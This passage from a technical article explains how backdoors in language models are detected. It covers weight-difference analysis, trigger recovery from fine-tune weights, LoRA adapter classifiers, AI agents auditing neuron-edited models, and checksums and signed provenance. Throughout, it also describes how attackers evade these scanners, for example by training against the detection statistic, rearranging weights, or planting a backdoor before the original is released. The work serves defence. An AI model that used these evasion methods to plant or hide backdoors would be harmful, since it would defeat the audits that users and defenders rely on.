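An attacker who knows about these scanners could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, so partial triggers no longer help the defender. Wen and colleagues did this for a trigger based on length and found that a sharper boundary reduced the attack's highest success rate. This training may not evade Microsoft's scanner, which can recover an exact trigger if the model leaks it. In Microsoft's experiment, Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers than the other two model families, but the scanner still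 detected all 12 of its backdoored versions.

Varying the response hinders the scanners more, because it violates BAIT's central assumption and weakens the attention and entropy signals in Microsoft's scanner. However, a varied response is also harder for the model to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues used models with around 4 billion parameters or more and a larger training set for the insecure-code backdoor, whereas a model with 270 million parameters could learn the fixed response.

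Using an input's length or topic as the trigger, instead of a phrase, hides it from a search for recurring strings, but the attacker loses some control over when the backdoor activates. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, ordinary conversations set off a backdoor once they grew long enough. That may suit an attacker who wants to harm the model's users, but it also gives those users more chances to notice. A trigger that requires one exact length is easier to control but also easier to weaken. Adding 100 clean training examples of that length cut its success rate from about 97% to 78%, while a backdoor that responded to any input above a length threshold still succeeded 95% of the time after a similar test.

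An attacker trying to evade Microsoft's scanner would gain most by stopping the model from leaking poisoned examples, because the scanner's later steps would then have nothing to search. Using fewer poisoned examples might help, but it can also make the backdoor unreliable, as it did in the agent experiments with fewer than 750 examples. The attacker could also continue training the model on clean text, but this might weaken the backdoor as well as the model's memory of the poisoned data. None of these studies measured whether leakage disappears before the backdoor does. Running the scanner repeatedly during such training, while measuring attack success, would give a much better estimate of how much attack success an attacker must give up to evade detection.

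## Reading weight changes and comparing a model with its original

Some triggers contain no words, so even a very good search for suspicious strings will miss them. But many of the models that people download are modified versions of public ones. A defender who gets the original from its developer can examine what somebody changed. For each weight matrix, the change is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original

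Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect model's removes everything the two have in common, so the defender doesn't have to guess a trigger or even run the suspect model. The difference includes every legitimate change as well as any backdoor, and the hard part is telling them apart.

### Size, rank and concentration

The size of a weight change is usually its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rank of the change is the number of independent directions in which it alters the layer's output, and its singular values give how strong it is in each direction. Concentration is the share of the change that falls on a few neurons. In the invented matrices below, each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron.

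| Change to a 4 × 4 matrix | Size | Singular values | Share of the squared size in the most changed row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry moves up or down by 0.1, and the four rows are orthogonal | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 25% |
| Every entry rises by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 25% |
| Every entry in one row rises by 0.2 and the rest stay as they were | 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 100% |

The first change resembles ordinary fine-tuning, which moves almost every weight slightly. The second resembles an adapter, which is low-rank by design but can affect every neuron. The third edits a single neuron. All three changes are the same size, and the adapter and the edited neuron also have the same singular values, but they differ in the last column.

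A very small edit can be almost impossible to notice in a model's behaviour yet obvious when the model's weights are compared with the original's. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a backdoored model in which about 0.0002% of 2.78 billion parameters, or roughly 5,600, had changed. On eight reference prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts is a small sample, but a user who tried a few ordinary questions would have noticed nothing. Comparing the two models' weights exposed a large outlier.

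A backdoor planted by training on poisoned examples is harder to isolate, because the same training also produces the intended changes. Both are spread across the weights, so the backdoor need not stand out in any single neuron.

### Finding the trigger in the difference

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a way to read part of the trigger from the difference between a model's weights and the original's. The method assumes that training a model to detect a word changes its early layers' response to that word more than their response to other words. It requires the original weights and about five clean fine-tunes of the original, which can be for unrelated tasks.

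For each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor runs the original model on a few neutral phrases ending in k and records the average activations x(k) that reach a given layer. The token's score is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

over the matrices through which the layer takes in the token. Here ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune. The score is high if the two models respond very differently to k at that layer.

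These scores are nearly useless by themselves, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same original. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and measures how unusual the suspect's score is:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for the clean pairs. Suppose "the" scores 2.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores only 0.9. If clean pairs average 1.9 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 1. If they average 0.5 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.05, its z is 8, so "ledger" is the better candidate. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

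The method repeats this at ten sites in the early layers, each the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. It then discards punctuation and short fragments, ranks the remaining tokens by their highest z, and returns the top one.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

The test models answered questions about capital cities, and normally gave the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user's wrong answer. Khilar fixed the method in writing before applying it to new triggers. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, both of which have fewer than 500 million parameters. The 14 models shared six trigger phrases, and models with the same base and trigger differed only in their random seeds. Khilar also chose which layers to read in the GPT-2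 models after experiments with the same phrases, so that part of the test was less independent.

The training data also contained honest phrases that resembled the trigger, so that a method could not succeed just by spotting an unusual phrase. For "Quartz ledger:" these were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". One weakness of this control is that "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "Basalt" occur in one. Unless the clean fine-tunes had been trained on the same phrases, the method could have been finding the words that appeared most often in the suspect model's training data, whether or not they triggered anything. For one model that had lost its backdoor, the top candidate was still a trigger token, which shows at least that the trace can exist without a working backdoor.

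Khilar reports that restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method finds a sign of the trigger but not the part of the model that implements it. An auditor who recovers "ledger" still has to run the model on likely phrases to confirm the backdoor, and needs another method to remove it.

The highest z can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. This test flagged every backdoored model, but also flagged two of six clean ones because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms.

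### Attackers who know the statistic

Khilar also built attacks against the method. It still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models when the attacker avoided some of the layers it reads, but it failed on all 16 models where the attacker avoided all of those layers and disguised the gap. With one disguise, all eight models kept an attack success rate of 100%. With the other, four of eight lost the backdoor, but no attacker has a reason to choose that disguise.

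A different attacker trained the model to evade the statistic itself. The method then recovered neither of the two triggers tested at any of four settings, while attack success stayed at 100% and accuracy didn't change. In all eight of these models, a token from the trigger still ranked first at one or more sites, but the method reports only the token with the highest score across sites, and that token no longer came from the trigger.

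Khilar suggests that listing the top token from each site would have found the trigger in all eight. This would give the auditor about ten candidates for every model, even clean ones, and nobody has measured how many false alarms would result. For one of the two triggers, the site Khilar names is also in a deeper layer than the method normally reads.

Some of the attackers in *Game of Trojans* lost a noticeable amount of accuracy by evading detection, but these attackers lost almost none. Each adaptive result covers only one or two random seeds per setting, on very small models, though an attacker needs to succeed only once.

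The fourteen recoveries don't conflict with the cryptographic results, because the attackers in those results construct the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who relies on poisoned training data is more limited, because training can install only a trigger check that it can learn from examples, and a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct such a check. If Kaneko is right, poisoned data can't produce a backdoor with the guarantees of the signature construction. A particular scan may still miss the backdoor, as the failures above show.

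### Turning the difference into words

Researchers can compare a model with its original, which they call model diffing, to search for what a backdoor makes the model say, rather than for its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods of this kind on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The behaviours planted in these versions included a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person.

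Their most successful method finds the strongest singular directions of ΔW in each layer. It then estimates how a small push along each direction would affect the model's output, averaged over ordinary text, and ranks the tokens the push would make more likely. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The method put a telling token among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without extra training to hide it on ordinary text.

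An auditor might have detected fewer than 11 of the 12 backdoors, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose in advance the words that would reveal them. They describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A real auditor would have to read several lists of tokens for every layer and notice that "whale" is odd.

They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A version of their method that looks for triggers often ranked the real one first or second, but it ranked the same phrase just as highly in the control. The method had found a phrase the model learned to read, whether or not that phrase set off a backdoor. Khilar's results have the same ambiguity. Any study of this kind needs such a control, because training data without a backdoor can also contain unusual repeated phrases.

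Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text detected plain backdoors as well as any other method. When the attacker trained the backdoored model to match the original on ordinary text, this comparison and one based on activations both failed, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. When the attacker rearranged the weights or limited which of them the training changed, the weight-based method failed and the other two were mostly unaffected. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a defender who has the original model should run at least one weight-based method and at least one that compares outputs or activations.

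Rearranging hidden units may help the attacker less than this suggests. It makes subtraction compare unrelated neurons, but honest fine-tuning leaves the units where they were. A defender who saw enormous differences in a model that behaved almost like the original would therefore have good reason to be suspicious, and could try to match up the units before subtracting again.

The directions in ΔW can also help detect triggered inputs at run time. An earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, flags inputs whose activations align unusually closely with the strongest directions. Khilar reports that it caught between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The operator needs the original model but doesn't have to interpret the directions first.

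### Adapters

A LoRA adapter, which users load alongside the original model, contains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product is the change to one of the model's weight matrices:

ΔW = BA

The adapter is therefore already the weight change, so the defender can examine it without subtracting the original model's weights. If A has 16 rows, the change has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measured five properties of the change to each of four attention matrices in a single layer: its size, its largest singular value, that value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values were spread, and whether a few entries were unusually large. A classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters made no errors on 50 new adapters of each kind, in any of three model families with 2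 to 3 billion parameters.

The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters per family, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The poisoned adapters in both the training and test sets used only two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". As with other classifiers trained on model collections, the result may not extend to adapters that someone else poisoned in another way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector.

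*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the weight change separated its backdoored adapters perfectly from its clean ones. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, size was the weakest of the five measurements, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61 when used alone. The two groups trained their adapters differently, so each classifier may partly reflect its own group's training recipe. An attacker can also easily change the size of an update, for example by training for longer.

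Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI's teams also found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models.

### AI agents as auditors

Researchers at Microsoft found that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a language model that runs commands as an agent. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) call the technique Lazarus in *Lazare, veni foras*. Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

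Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), adds that frontier agents, AI agents built on the most capable models, can spot the edits. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security firm Exabeam, objected to this claim in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, saying that the announcement gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs.

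Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 114 edited models and 103 clean public ones, and they report detection and false positive rates. Each audit covered one model and had a two-hour limit. The auditors could read the weights and run the model, but they had no original to compare it with and no information about the trigger or the attack.

| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
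|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors raised very few false alarms. GPT-6 Astra found 73% of the edited models but never declared a model clean, so it could not have approved any for use. Claude Opus 5.5 did declare models clean, including 47 that had been edited. In a repository where 1 model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's alarms would be correct.

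The paper's headline figure comes from a separate detector, which flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). It uses five measurements of the neurons in the model's last block and does not need the original model for comparison. Two of the measurements came from studying how the AI auditors recognised edits, and the other three came from knowing how Lazarus constructs them. With only the two measurements from the auditors, the detector caught as many edited models but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. Much of its accuracy therefore depends on the defender already knowing how the attack works.

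The test was also fairly easy. All 114 edited models were variants of three base models, and Zeng and colleagues divided them between training and testing at random. The detector may partly have learned to recognise those base models, since only three of the clean models were unedited versions of them. With 31 clean models in the test, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

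Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The paper doesn't resolve this objection. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on edits of the same family.

Tanveer built a scanner for language models that can also work without the original. It combines statistics on the weights with a search for triggers and an inspection of activations and outputs. Among 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". The "backdoored" label is informative, but a buyer looking for a safe model would have learned almost nothing, because the scanner cleared none. Tanveer used the same 22 models while developing the scanner, so the results don't show how well it would work on new models, let alone against an attacker who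 had studied it.

### What a trusted original adds

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, is more cautious about scans without an original than the announcement's headline. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, he says that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. The rates above all come from audits without an original, so they don't show how much having one would help. But an original clearly helps with this type of edit. In one model, Lazarus changed 7 neurons in a layer of more than 12,000. If the supplier claims that the model is an exact copy, only those seven neurons in the layer differ from the original. If the supplier has fine-tuned it, all the neurons may differ, but those seven should differ far more than the rest.

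An attacker who expects the comparison could try to spread the edit over more neurons or hide it among other changes. The supplier would then have to explain those changes, as with the noise in Sparse Backdoor.

To check that a model is an exact copy of the original, the defender can compare checksums instead of subtracting the weights. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. If the model's checksum matches the one the developer published, nobody has edited the file since. The buyer has to get the published checksum from the developer because, as Tanveer points out, a checksum supplied with a malicious file is no evidence of how the model behaves.

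A checksum can't show whether someone has tampered with a modified model, since honest modifications change the checksum too. Sometimes the buyer can repeat the modification. For example, storing the weights with fewer digits is often a fixed procedure, so a buyer who applies it to the original should get the same file as the supplier. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, but the supplier can instead provide a signed manifest, a record of which model they started from and what they did to it. The signature lets the buyer check who made the record and whether anyone has altered the model since.

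Signed records make checkpoint comparison more useful because they identify the original model whose weights the defender should subtract. A dishonest supplier can still sign a false record, or list a model that already contains the backdoor as the original. Zeng and colleagues note that provenance establishes who signed a model and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe.

Comparison also fails when the backdoor is older than the original. Let W₀ be the honest weights, b the change that plants a backdoor and f a later round of honest fine-tuning. If the attacker edits the model after its release, the difference from the original is b + f, and the defender has something to find. If the released original already contains b, the difference is

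(W₀ + b + f) − (W₀ + b) = f

and the backdoor cancels out. This happens if the developer planted it deliberately, or if somebody slipped poisoned documents into the original's training data. The developer's signature would be valid in both cases, and every checksum would match.

Developers can detect backdoors somewhat better than their customers can, because they have earlier versions of the model. If an employee edits the weights between the end of training and the release, comparing the released weights with those saved at the end of training will show the change. The comparison won't show a backdoor that the model learned during training, because no version of the model was trained without the poisoned data. To find that kind of backdoor, the developer would have to search the training data or scan the model without a clean version for comparison.
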